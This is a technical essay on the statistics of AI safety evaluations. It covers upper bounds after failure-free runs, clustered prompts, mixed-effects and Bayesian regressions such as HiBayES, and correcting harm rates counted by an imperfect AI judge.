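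This comparison favours the Bayesian model because the model assumes the same distributions that generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by generating θ in other ways, and the coverage of the model's intervals stayed close to the stated level. But in the runs with fixed values of θ, they still drew d from the distribution the model assumes, which an evaluator with real prompt families doesn't know.

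For comparisons between two models on the same questions, they drew two accuracy rates and a correlation that was usually positive. At small sample sizes, the coverage of every non-Bayesian method fell well short. The paired normal interval covered about as well as the Bayesian one when the two models had the same true rate, but it fell behind as the gap between the models grew. The problem is clearest when both models pass every prompt, because the interval for their difference is then 0 ± 0.

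The 92.5% is an average over all accuracy rates from 0 to 1. Only about one in 100 of the simulated rates implies a failure rate below 1%, so very poor coverage there barely changes the average. The extra tests used fixed accuracy rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, so the failure rate closest to a typical harm rate was 5%. With 100 trials, the Wald interval's exact coverage is 87.7% at a 5% failure rate and 63.3% at 1%. The recommended Beta interval has zero coverage for failure rates below 0.025%, but this also barely affects the average because those rates make up one four-thousandth of the range over which Bowyer and colleagues averaged. Good average coverage is a sensible standard for someone who will test models of every ability, but a safety evaluator knows in advance that the rate is probably near zero and needs good coverage there.

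### The rule of three

After a clean run, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound has a simple form. If the harm rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The approximation uses ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996. Doctors have long used the rule for complications that have not yet happened. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember it when they read of a zero complication rate, but limit it to samples of more than 30 patients. For smaller samples, Browne (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, proposes 3/(n + 1.7), which is within about 1% of the exact bound for three or more trials.

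AdvBench is a public list of 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, the rule of three gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 3/520, or 0.58%. The exact bound is 0.57%, about one in 174. The upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n, or 0.71% here. The evaluator should choose between the one-sided bound and the two-sided interval before seeing the result.

The bound also shows how little a small run with no failures can support. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, counted no false admissions among 20 test components and reported the exact upper limit of 13.9%. The protocol returned the verdict "safety confirmed" because this limit was below the 20% tolerance set in advance. Anyone who sees the verdict without the tolerance will think the result is much stronger than it is.

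### How far a clean run should change a belief

An upper bound tells a reader which rates the data make implausible, but not how much more confident to be that a model is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July, measures this with a likelihood ratio. It compares an elevated harm rate p_u with an acceptable one p_s, usually half as large. After a clean run of n prompts, the ratio of the two probabilities is

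Λ₀ = ((1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s))^n

Multiplying the prior odds of the elevated rate by Λ₀ gives the new odds. For 1% against 0.5% on AdvBench, Λ₀ is 0.073, so a clean run cuts the odds almost fourteenfold. For 0.1% against 0.05% it is 0.77, which hardly changes them. One can also fix the desired Λ₀, which Kaur calls τ, and solve for n:

n ≥ ln τ / ln((1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)) ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

| What a clean run should achieve | Prompts at a 1% harm rate | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
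|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Leave a model at this rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

The middle row is the rule of three solved for n. A model with a 1% harm rate has a 5% chance of passing all 299 prompts, but this is not the probability that a model that passes is unsafe. A model with a 0.5% harm rate would also pass only 22% of the time, so passing lowers the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of 4.5, not 20.

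The required reduction in the odds depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay and the prior odds are O₀, Kaur's decision rule requires τ = 1/(L × O₀). With L = 100 and even prior odds, the odds must fall by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean prompts at a 1% rate and 92,097 at 0.01%.

The number of prompts needed grows in inverse proportion to the harm rate, so any limit on test size determines the lowest rate about which a clean run, one with no failures, is informative. Kaur sets the limit at 100,000 independent prompts. A clean run of that size can halve the odds of a given rate relative to half that rate only if the given rate is at least about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. For lower rates, a clean run still gives an upper bound, but it reduces these odds by less than a factor of two.

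Kaur calls the result an impossibility theorem, but acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. The boundary also depends on the choices behind it. If the test must cut the odds tenfold, the boundary rises to about one in 22,000. Running a million prompts would lower either boundary by a factor of ten. A stricter scoring rule that counts borderline answers as harmful would raise the harm rate and could bring it back above the boundary, but the claim would then concern a different harm. Estimating rates too low for such tests to count requires other methods, which are covered later.

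Skilled attackers can also get more information out of each attempt. Kaur imagines an adaptive campaign that breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, about as much as 4,400 prompts would at a rate of 0.1%. These percentages are illustrative, and measuring the 90% figure would require a reference model known to be unsafe. A whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the previous answer.

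Kaur also claims that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. For AdvBench this holds at harm rates above about 0.13%. The comparison is less striking than it sounds, because a single failure can also be evidence for a lower rate. In 520 prompts, one would expect 5.2 failures at a rate of 1% and 2.6 at 0.5%, so zero failures and one failure both favour the lower rate.

### Eight suites measured by their size

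The preprint applies these formulas to eight evaluation suites, including AdvBench and HarmBench (400 prompts). It uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumed harm rates, and does not test any models. At a harm rate of 1%, seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. At 0.1%, none has enough. A model with that rate would pass StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73% of the time, AdvBench's 520 prompts 59% of the time, and the largest suite, with 2,100 items, 12% of the time.

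Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the harm rate of one. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, a comparison would detect the difference in 22.6% of repetitions with AdvBench and 59.3% with the largest suite. Kaur estimates that 80% power requires about 3,679 prompts per model. This assumes the two models' results are independent, so a paired comparison could need fewer.

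The audit is limited because the suites measure different things. The 250 prompts counted for XSTest are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much. SafetyBench, the largest suite, consists of multiple-choice questions. Zero failures on either suite would not bound the rate of harmful answers, however many prompts it had. Kaur acknowledges this but defends the single scale, arguing that developers cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim.

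### Are prompts independent draws?

All the calculations from the rule of three onward assume n independent trials with the same harm rate. AdvBench's prompts are not a random sample from a population, and some requests are far more likely than others to get a harmful response from a model. Whether the 0.57% bound still holds depends on the quantity we want to estimate.

The bound holds if the target is the average harm rate on these 520 prompts. Suppose prompt i has its own harm rate pᵢ and the model answers each prompt independently. The probability of a clean run is the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ). A product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal, so this probability is at most (1 − p̄)^520, where p̄ is the average rate. Unequal harm rates therefore make a clean run less likely than the formula assumes, so the bound is, if anything, too cautious. It also holds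 if some prompts paraphrase others.

The bound also holds for the wider population of similar prompts, even if their harm rates differ, as long as the prompts are independent draws and the model answers each one once. Prompts from the same family aren't independent. If a model resists one version of a request, it will probably resist the others, so a run with no failures becomes more likely at any given harm rate. Suppose the 520 prompts were 52 random families of ten, and each family's harm rate came from a beta distribution. The bound would then depend on ρ as follows.

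| Between-family share of variance (ρ) | 95% upper bound after 520 clean prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 0.82% |
| 0.5 | 1.96% |
| 1 | 5.60% |

The usual shortcut divides n by the variance factor for clusters, here 1 + 9ρ, but Kaur warns that it is only a rough guide. The shortcut gives 1.09% at ρ = 0.1 and 3.1% at ρ = 0.5. The factor describes the loss of precision in an average, and here it overstates the loss for a count of zero.

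Under the preprint's reporting template, evaluators should estimate ρ from the run or state an upper limit for it. After a run with no failures, they can only state a limit, because the run gives no evidence about whether failures cluster and every value of ρ fits the data equally well. An evaluator could take ρ from an older model that failed some of the same prompts, but would have to assume that the new model's failures cluster in the same way.

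Repeated answers to one prompt are also far from independent. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) collected three answers for each pairing of a prompt and a model. Overall, 14.4% of the answers were failures, but 81.7% of the pairs had none. If all answers had failed independently at the average rate, only 63% of the pairs would have had no failures. One model failed much more often than the others, but accounting for that raises the expected share only to about 65%. A beta distribution of harm rates that fits both observed numbers has a ρ of about 0.8, which partly reflects differences between models.

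A ρ that high would greatly raise the upper bound from a run with no failures in five answers to each of 520 independent prompts. The bound is 0.12% if all 2,600 answers are treated as independent. At ρ = 0.8, the bound for the population of prompts is about 0.40%, not much better than the 0.57% from one answer per prompt.

A single answer is a poor guide to how a model treats a particular prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and found that one answer disagreed with the majority of 20 answers for about 7.5% of prompts. This doesn't bias the average harm rate, because the probability that a single answer is harmful equals that prompt's own harm rate. But because answers to the same prompt vary, an evaluator has to state whether the trial is a prompt or an answer.

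Kaur illustrates the confusion with Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Counting by prompt gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so this interval is for the rate at which at least one of five responses is harmful. The card doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, which could be anywhere from 4 (0.24%) to 20 (1.2%) of the 1,640 sampled. In nine such disclosures from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none with the information about dependence needed to correct the interval.

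Even with perfect independence, the bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But those queries come from ordinary use, and the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to check this against.

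## Twenty-two models on three benchmarks

An evaluator needs a value of ρ to correct an interval for clustering, but can't estimate one from a run with few or no failures. One option is to test many models on the same prompts and analyse all the results in a single regression, assuming that prompts differ in much the same way for every model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) applies such a regression to 22 leading language models on three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages).

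These benchmarks test ability rather than safety, but the method needs only a yes or no for each answer, so an evaluator can count harmful answers instead of correct ones and use the same formulas. However, harm rates are much closer to zero than most test scores, and some default settings that work for ability fail badly at such low rates.

### One average and two standard errors

Suppose a model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, and it answers each of N questions R times. NIST's two targets, benchmark accuracy (the average pᵢ on this list) and generalized accuracy (the average across similar questions), have the same estimate: the share of correct answers to each question, p̂ᵢ, averaged over the questions. Only the standard errors differ, because the variance between questions drops out for a fixed list. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running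 Buy?*, give both versions for a coding test:

SE(benchmark) = √( W/(NR) )

SE(generalized) = √( (B + W/R)/N )

W is the average variance within a question, estimated by averaging p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) × R/(R − 1) over the questions. B is the variance between questions, estimated by s² − W/R, where s² is the variance of the N question averages. With this estimate of B, the second formula simplifies to s/√N, the usual standard error of an average.

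NIST therefore finds that the usual formula is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The model scores exactly 50% on every rerun, but with 100 problems the usual formula gives a margin of about ten points either way.

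In NIST's results for GPQA-Diamond, the usual intervals for benchmark accuracy were much wider than the correct ones. For generalized accuracy, the usual intervals were the widest, averaging repeated answers gave narrower ones, and the regression gave the narrowest. The estimates themselves were similar. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the 198 or so questions in a benchmark like this one, but not on the population of questions it represents.

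Zhou and colleagues measured how much the choice matters. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. The median ρ was 0.744. At that value, a model that passes half of its runs would have these margins:

| Calculation | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|
| These 99 problems only | ± 2.2 |
| All 495 runs treated as independent | ± 4.4 |
| Population of similar problems | ± 8.8 |

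Treating the runs as independent gives an interval that is about twice as wide as it should be for one target and about half as wide as it should be for the other. With intervals for the population, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

On this benchmark, more answers per problem could narrow the population interval by at most 14% for the median model. How many to collect depends on prices. If a new problem costs c_p and one answer costs c_g, the population interval is narrowest for a given budget at

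R = √( W × c_p / (B × c_g) )

Given the variances Zhou and colleagues measured, five answers per problem would be the best choice if a problem cost about 88 times as much as an answer. The ratio may well be that high for a safety team that writes attack prompts by hand, but a team that generates them automatically would do better to spend its money on new prompts.

The correct formula for a fixed list can still fail when R is small. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics testing platform MathArena, reports a simulation with four answers per question. The simulation treated fitted success probabilities as the true ones and repeated each evaluation 1,000 times. Intervals based on the within-question variance covered the true benchmark average only 87.75% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from leaving out the factor R/(R − 1), which with four answers makes the standard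 error 13% too small and would by itself lower coverage to about 91%.

MathArena instead treats all answers as independent, because that interval covered the truth 95.99% of the time. This is weak evidence for the formula, which should give intervals that are too wide for a fixed list of questions. The average may combine coverage that is too high at middling scores with coverage that is too low near 0% and 100%, where the interval's width shrinks toward zero. Safety results lie near one of those ends.

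### The regression

Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so the regression works with their logits. The logit of p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for a probability of 50%, −4.6 for 1% and +4.6 for 99%. In its simplest form, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) is

logit(pᵢⱼ) = α + βᵢ + uⱼ, with uⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that language model i gives a correct (or harmful) answer to question j. The intercept α sets the overall level, βᵢ raises or lowers it for model i, and uⱼ does the same for question j. The model effects are "fixed", meaning that the regression estimates a separate number for each. The regression treats the question effects as "random" draws from a common bell curve, and it estimates the curve's spread σ from all the questions and models together.

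The choice between fixed and random effects largely determines what the result applies to. In *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), several models answered the same yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. Its regression has fixed effects for the models and questions and a random effect for each paper, so its conclusions apply to papers in general but only to those questions. Analyses of harm usually use a random effect for the prompts. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) does this for repeated answers to prompts from several benchmarks, including SafetyBench and the bias test BBQ.

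The regression's output is in logits. To get an average harm rate, we have to convert to probabilities and then average over the prompt effects uⱼ. Setting uⱼ to zero and converting α + βᵢ to a probability gives the rate for a typical prompt instead. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a GLMM for successful attacks in which the prompt effects had a standard deviation of 1.52. Suppose a typical prompt has a 1% chance of a harmful answer. A prompt one standard deviation more dangerous then has a 4.4% chance, and one a standard deviation safer has a 0.2% chance. Averaged over the bell curve of prompt effects, the harm rate is 2.7%, so setting uⱼ to zero would understate it by almost two thirds.

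The usual remedy is to draw thousands of values of u from Normal(0, σ²), convert each α + βᵢ + u to a probability and average the probabilities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes this step for the success rates of people working with and without a language model. For an interval, the evaluator draws many plausible combinations of α, βᵢ and σ from their estimated joint distribution, computes the average rate for each and takes the middle 95% of those averages. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator instead averages the fitted probabilities of the questions actually on the list.

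The regression also separates the variance within questions from the variance between them, which can reveal differences that don't show up in an average. A group of models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a BIG-Bench Hard task about reading small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", a task from the same benchmark about whether arguments are valid. NIST found that the models were more consistent on each "Penguins in a Table" question, but that those questions differed more from one another. Repeating the questions would therefore narrow a population interval more for "Formal Fallacies". Two safety tests with equal harm rates can differ in the same way.

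### When the regression is wrong

NIST concludes that the regression gives narrower valid intervals "when well specified", meaning when its assumptions fit the data. The intervals are narrower because of those assumptions, and they may not be valid if the assumptions are false.

It is easy to leave a level out of the hierarchy. Suppose that 200 prompts are really 20 templates in ten versions each, and that 30% of the variance between prompt scores lies between templates. A regression with prompt effects but no template effects treats the prompts as 200 independent draws. This understates the variance of the average by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so a nominal 95% interval covers the true average only about 69% of the time. Adding a random effect for the template fixes this, but only if the evaluator knows which prompts share a template.

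The bell curve may also have the wrong shape. *Breakdown-Resistant Hierarchical Bayesian Calibration for Multi-Center Clinical Trials* (2026) reports simulations in which some of the data did not follow the assumed pattern. With a normal distribution for the differences between hospitals, 95% intervals for the unaffected hospitals had 58.1% coverage at 30% contamination and 1.9% at 60%. A distribution with heavier tails kept coverage above 97%. In a safety test, a handful of jailbreaks that always succeed could similarly affect estimates for the ordinary prompts, though the size of the effect would differ.

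Wrong assumptions do the most damage when the evaluator extrapolates. In the invented evaluation of 200 prompts with five answers each, 196 prompts had no flagged answers. Suppose the evaluator wants to estimate the share of prompts that would give at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts. If those 196 prompts never fail, the share is about 2%. If each of them fails once in 1,000 answers, the share is about 11%, yet all 980 of their answers would still have had a 38% chance of being harmless. The data therefore hardly distinguish the two cases, but fitting a bell curve will still produce a best estimate, and may put a narrow interval around it. Ye shows that when the number of attempts is much larger than the number of runs, the data support only a lower bound, and attributes the narrow intervals of parametric methods to their assumed distribution.

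Simpler corrections also work poorly for this kind of quantity. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* tested 95% intervals for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Even after being widened to account for related questions, the intervals contained the true value only 76% to 85% of the time.

Some errors are visible in the regression's output. The estimated question effects on GPQA-Diamond show that chemistry was especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. An evaluator who sees such a pattern can add subject as a variable, but the output gives no similar sign of prompts that nobody thought to include.

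### Partial pooling and HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a Bayesian version of the same regression. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe it together with a software package. In their simplest example, domain j has nⱼ questions, and

correct answersⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ), logit(pⱼ) ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

The centre μ and the spread σ have their own prior distributions. A computer then draws thousands of samples from the joint posterior distribution of all the parameters. More complicated versions nest subdomains within domains and domains within language models.

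All domains share μ and σ, so the results in one domain influence the estimates for the others. This is partial pooling, a compromise between analysing each domain separately and combining all the data. For a simpler example, suppose the harm rates of different prompt families follow a Beta(1, 19) distribution, which has a mean of 5% and carries as much weight as 20 prompts. The estimate for a family is then (harmful answers + 1)/(prompts + 20).

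| Prompt family | Harmful answers | Rate on its own | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2 of 10 | 20% | 10% |
| Weapons | 0 of 10 | 0% | 3.3% |
| Hacking | 40 of 200 | 20% | 18.6% |

The fraud estimate moves halfway or more toward the common mean because ten prompts are weak evidence, while the hacking estimate hardly moves. Pooling also narrows the intervals. The 95% credible interval for fraud is 2.2% to 22.8%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval is 2.5% to 55.6%. In a real analysis, the 5% and the 20 would also be estimates, and very uncertain ones with only three families.

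In large samples, partial pooling makes little difference. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Luettgau and colleagues obtained 95% intervals of 44% to 49% on 1,257 coding questions and 83% to 85% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The textbook formula gives practically the same intervals. Luettgau and colleagues warn that conventional error bars are much narrower and encourage overconfidence, but the conventional bars in their comparison show one standard error, not a 95% interval.

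They also propose treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is dangerous for safety evaluations. Suppose a new model has no failures in 20 prompts. With a uniform prior, its narrowest 95% interval is 0% to 13%. If an older model's interval is 1% to 2%, the rule treats the two as equivalent, even though the new model could be several times as harmful.

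HiBayES is most promising for small evaluations, where Luettgau and colleagues claim it gives reliable estimates from fewer than 20 data points. Their evidence comes from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of 11,650 attempts, so the data were scarce for each task but not for the analysis as a whole. They show that the regression gives usable estimates and that some versions fit better than others, but they don't simulate data with a known true rate to check whether the 95% intervals contain that rate 95% of the time. The simulation by Bowyer and colleagues is better evidence for Bayesian intervals in small samples, though it makes more favourable assumptions.

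### Tasks that always or never succeed

On most GAIA tasks, a model either succeeded on all its attempts or failed on all of them. Ordinary logistic regression with a separate fixed effect for each task has no finite estimate for such tasks. Likewise, if every answer to a prompt is harmless, the best-fitting logit for that prompt is minus infinity. *LLM Novice Uplift* therefore screens for groups in which all outcomes are the same. Random effects and priors keep the estimates finite, but for these tasks they also determine how far the estimates are from 0% or 100%.

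Luettgau and colleagues compared two versions of their regression. In the plain binomial version, the linear formula fixes each task's success rate. In the beta-binomial version, the formula gives only an expected rate p, and the actual rate comes from

Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ)

This φ corresponds to d in the simulation by Bowyer and colleagues. When φ is small, most rates lie near 0% or 100%. The beta-binomial version fitted the GAIA data better, as one would expect with so many tasks' rates near those extremes.

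If a task has an expected success rate of 50% but no successes in ten attempts, its estimated rate is 25% (5/20) when φ is 10 and 2.4% (0.25/10.5) when φ is 0.5. Luettgau and colleagues give φ a prior with a mean of 10. On GAIA, hundreds of mixed results can outweigh this prior, but a safety test with no failures contains no information about φ, so the prior determines the estimate of φ.

The prior for the overall rate matters even more. The main component of μ in HiBayES has a Normal(0, 1) prior in logits, which puts 95% of its weight between success rates of 12% and 88%. That is reasonable for a test of ability but works very badly for a single harm rate. After 100 harmless answers to 100 prompts, the 95% credible interval would run from about 1.1% to 7.2%, compared with 0.03% to 3.6% under a uniform prior. With 100 prompts, the interval would therefore never cover a true harm rate below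 1.1%, while the uniform-prior interval has the same problem only below 0.03%. A prior centred on −4.6 with a standard deviation of 2, which puts 95% of its weight between 0.02% and 34%, would suit a safety test much better. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior before fitting the model, which should reveal the problem.

### When a credible interval has 95% coverage

A 95% credible interval has 95% coverage on average, even in small samples, if the true rates are drawn from the prior and the rest of the model is correct. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) explains that the classical guarantee for methods that learn the prior from many related tasks also averages over both the true values and the data. A strict confidence interval must have at least 95% coverage for each true value separately.

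If the rates of the prompt families above follow Beta(1, 19), the pooled intervals have 95% coverage averaged over all families. But for a family of ten prompts, coverage is 99.9% if the true rate is 5% and 62% if it is 20%. In the 20% case, the interval lies entirely below the true rate whenever fewer than two answers are harmful. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) finds that coverage with the Normal(0, 1) prior also depends on the sample size, the true rate and how far that rate is from the prior's centre of 50%.

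With enough data, a smooth prior has little influence and the two kinds of interval nearly coincide, provided the statistical model is right and the true rate is neither 0 nor 1. For rare harms, having enough data depends more on the number of failures than on the number of prompts. A thousand prompts at a harm rate of 0.1% produce one failure on average, so the prior still has considerable influence. An evaluator who wants to claim 95% coverage for a particular family or model should therefore simulate that coverage at the low rates a safe model would have and at the higher rates that would make release unacceptable.

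## Harm counted by an imperfect AI judge

The intervals so far assume that every label is correct. If an AI judge assigns the labels, they are intervals for its flag rate, the share of outputs it calls harmful, which can be far from the harm rate. In an invented example, a judge labels 10,000 independent outputs of a model and flags 300, or 3%. In a separate calibration set, the judge flags 85 of the 100 outputs that people call harmful, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.85. It passes 392 of the 400 that people call harmless, so its estimated specificity is 0.98. The textbook interval for the flag rate runs from 2.7% to 3.3%, but after correcting for the judge's errors, the best estimate of the harm rate is about 1.2%.

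### From the flag rate to the harm rate

Let h be the harm rate, f the flag rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The judge can flag an output in two ways. Either the output is harmful (probability h) and the judge catches it (probability s), or the output is harmless (1 − h) and the judge flags it by mistake (1 − c). Adding the two gives

f = hs + (1 − h)(1 − c) = (1 − c) + h(s + c − 1)

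The flag rate is therefore a straight line in h. It starts at the false-flag rate, 1 − c, for a model that does no harm, and rises with slope J = s + c − 1. Solving for h and putting in the estimates gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

ĥ = (f̂ + ĉ − 1)/(ŝ + ĉ − 1)

In the example, the harm rate is 0.01/0.83, or 1.2%. Counting outputs confirms this. If about 120 of the 10,000 outputs are harmful, the judge correctly flags 102 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,880, or about 198. Two thirds of the 300 flags are therefore mistakes, even though the judge classifies 98% of harmless outputs correctly.

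The raw flag rate can also be too low. Wrong flags and missed harm cancel out when the true harm rate h equals (1 − c)/(2 − s − c), which is 11.8% for this judge. The flag rate is too high when h is below that value, as it nearly always is for well-behaved models, and too low when h is above it.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Chungpa Lee and colleagues, applies this estimator to AI judges but counts correct answers instead of harmful ones. If "correct" means harmless, the paper's sensitivity is the specificity used here, and vice versa. The formulas below are the paper's, rewritten for harm.

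### Why specificity dominates

The delta method needs the slope of ĥ with respect to each of its three inputs. Differentiating the formula gives 1/J for the flag rate, (1 − h)/J for the specificity and −h/J for the sensitivity. An error in the specificity affects every harmless output, so it counts almost fully when harm is rare. An error in the sensitivity affects only the harmful outputs, so it hardly counts. The test outputs and the calibration set are independent, so there are no covariance terms. With n test outputs, m₁ harmful calibration outputs and m₀ harmless ones, squaring the slopes and multiplying by the binomial variances gives

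variance of ĥ = [ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − h)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + h² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / J²

| Input | Its own standard error (points) | Slope | Contribution to the error in ĥ (points) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, 3% of 10,000 | 0.17 | 1.20 | 0.21 | 5.7% |
| Specificity, 0.98 from 400 | 0.70 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 93.9% |
| Sensitivity, 0.85 from 100 | 3.57 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.4% |

The contributions combine to a standard error of 0.86 points, so the 95% half-width is 1.69 points, compared with 0.33 for the raw flag rate. The interval runs from −0.5% to 2.9%. An evaluator who treated the sensitivity and specificity as known exactly would report ±0.40 points, which is far too narrow.

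The interval is so wide because the calibration set leaves the judge's false-flag rate uncertain. The judge wrongly flagged eight of 400 harmless outputs, which gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of about 0.9% to 3.9% for that rate. The observed flag rate of 3% lies inside that range, so all 300 flags could be mistakes. Running the judge on more outputs wouldn't solve this, because the half-width would still be 1.64 points even with infinitely many. Reducing it to 0.6 points, half of the estimated harm rate, would take about 5,700 harmless calibration outputs instead of 400.

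Medical testing has the same problem. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects the HIV rate from a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive on a rapid test. The correction lowers the rate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from the estimate of the test's specificity, which was based on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive.

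The binomial variances also assume independent outputs. If several answers share a prompt, the clustered variance should replace the binomial one in the first term. This changes little in the example because the first term is small. Multiplying it by 3.8, the factor in the invented evaluation of 200 prompts, raises the half-width only from 1.69 to 1.82 points. Clusters among the harmless calibration outputs would widen the interval much more. Edwards and colleagues mention a bootstrap that resamples both data sets, which handles clusters if the evaluator resamples whole prompts in each.

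### The Lang-Reiczigel interval

The plain delta-method interval breaks down in small calibration sets. If the judge makes no mistakes on 50 harmless outputs, the estimated specificity is 1 and its estimated variance is zero, which is the fault of the Wald interval again. Lee and colleagues therefore use an interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014 for the prevalence of disease. It adds imaginary observations, called pseudo-counts, to all three samples. Each half of the calibration set gets one extra correct label and one extra mistake. The test set gets z²/2 extra flagged outputs and as many extra passed ones, about 1.92 of each for a 95% interval, which is also how the Wilson interval gets its centre. A tilde marks the adjusted values:

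f̃ = (n f̂ + z²/2)/(n + z²), c̃ = (m₀ĉ + 1)/(m₀ + 2), s̃ = (m₁ŝ + 1)/(m₁ + 2)

The adjusted harm rate h̃ is the Rogan-Gladen formula applied to these values, and J̃ is s̃ + c̃ − 1. With ñ = n + z², m̃₀ = m₀ + 2 and m̃₁ = m₁ + 2, the interval is

h̃ + d ± (z/J̃) × √( f̃(1 − f̃)/ñ + (1 − h̃)² c̃(1 − c̃)/m̃₀ + h̃² s̃(1 − s̃)/m̃₁ )

where the shift d is

d = 2z² × ( h̃ s̃(1 − s̃)/m̃₁ − (1 − h̃) c̃(1 − c̃)/m̃₀ )

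Limits below 0 or above 1 move to 0 or 1.

Adding d corrects an interval that is placed too symmetrically around the plug-in estimate. The standard error depends on the harm rate. When most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, the factor (1 − h)² makes the standard error larger at low harm rates, so the data are compatible with values further below the estimate than above it. Keeping every harm rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the estimate, as the Wilson interval does, gives a shift of the same form as d and a similar size. Adding d does not remove the estimate's bias, because the two have the same sign. They also look alike, since the second-order bias in the appendix of Lee and colleagues is the same difference between a sensitivity term and a specificity term, divided by J². The bias in the example is only about −0.005 points and can be ignored.

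| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Adjusted flag rate | 3.02% |
| Adjusted specificity, 393/402 | 0.978 |
| Adjusted sensitivity, 86/102 | 0.843 |
| Adjusted harm rate | 0.95% |
| Shift | −0.03 points |
| Half-width | 1.79 points |
| 95% interval | −0.88% to 2.71%, reported as 0% to 2.7% |

One imaginary mistake among 400 harmless outputs lowers the estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point. The same formula with z = 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.4%. This is lower than the raw flag rate of 3%, which helps a developer who wants to show that harm is rare. But the evaluation cannot rule out a harm rate of zero.

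The adjustment improves coverage. If the true harm rate were 1.2% and the judge's true sensitivity and specificity were 0.85 and 0.98, the unadjusted interval would contain the harm rate about 93% of the time, and when it missed, it would usually be too high. The adjusted interval would contain the harm rate slightly more than 95% of the time.

### Simulated judges and real votes

In the main simulation of Lee and colleagues, the judge flags 70% of harmful outputs and passes 90% of harmless ones. They varied the true harm rate from 0% to 100% in steps of five points and simulated 10,000 evaluations at each rate, each with 1,000 test outputs, 100 harmful calibration outputs and 100 harmless ones. Coverage of the adjusted interval stayed close to 95% at every rate. The interval around the raw flag rate almost never contained the true rate, except at the few rates where the judge's two kinds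 of error nearly cancel. Results were similar with other combinations of 70% and 90%, and with 500 calibration outputs. But they tested no harm rates between 0% and 5%, where most safety results lie.

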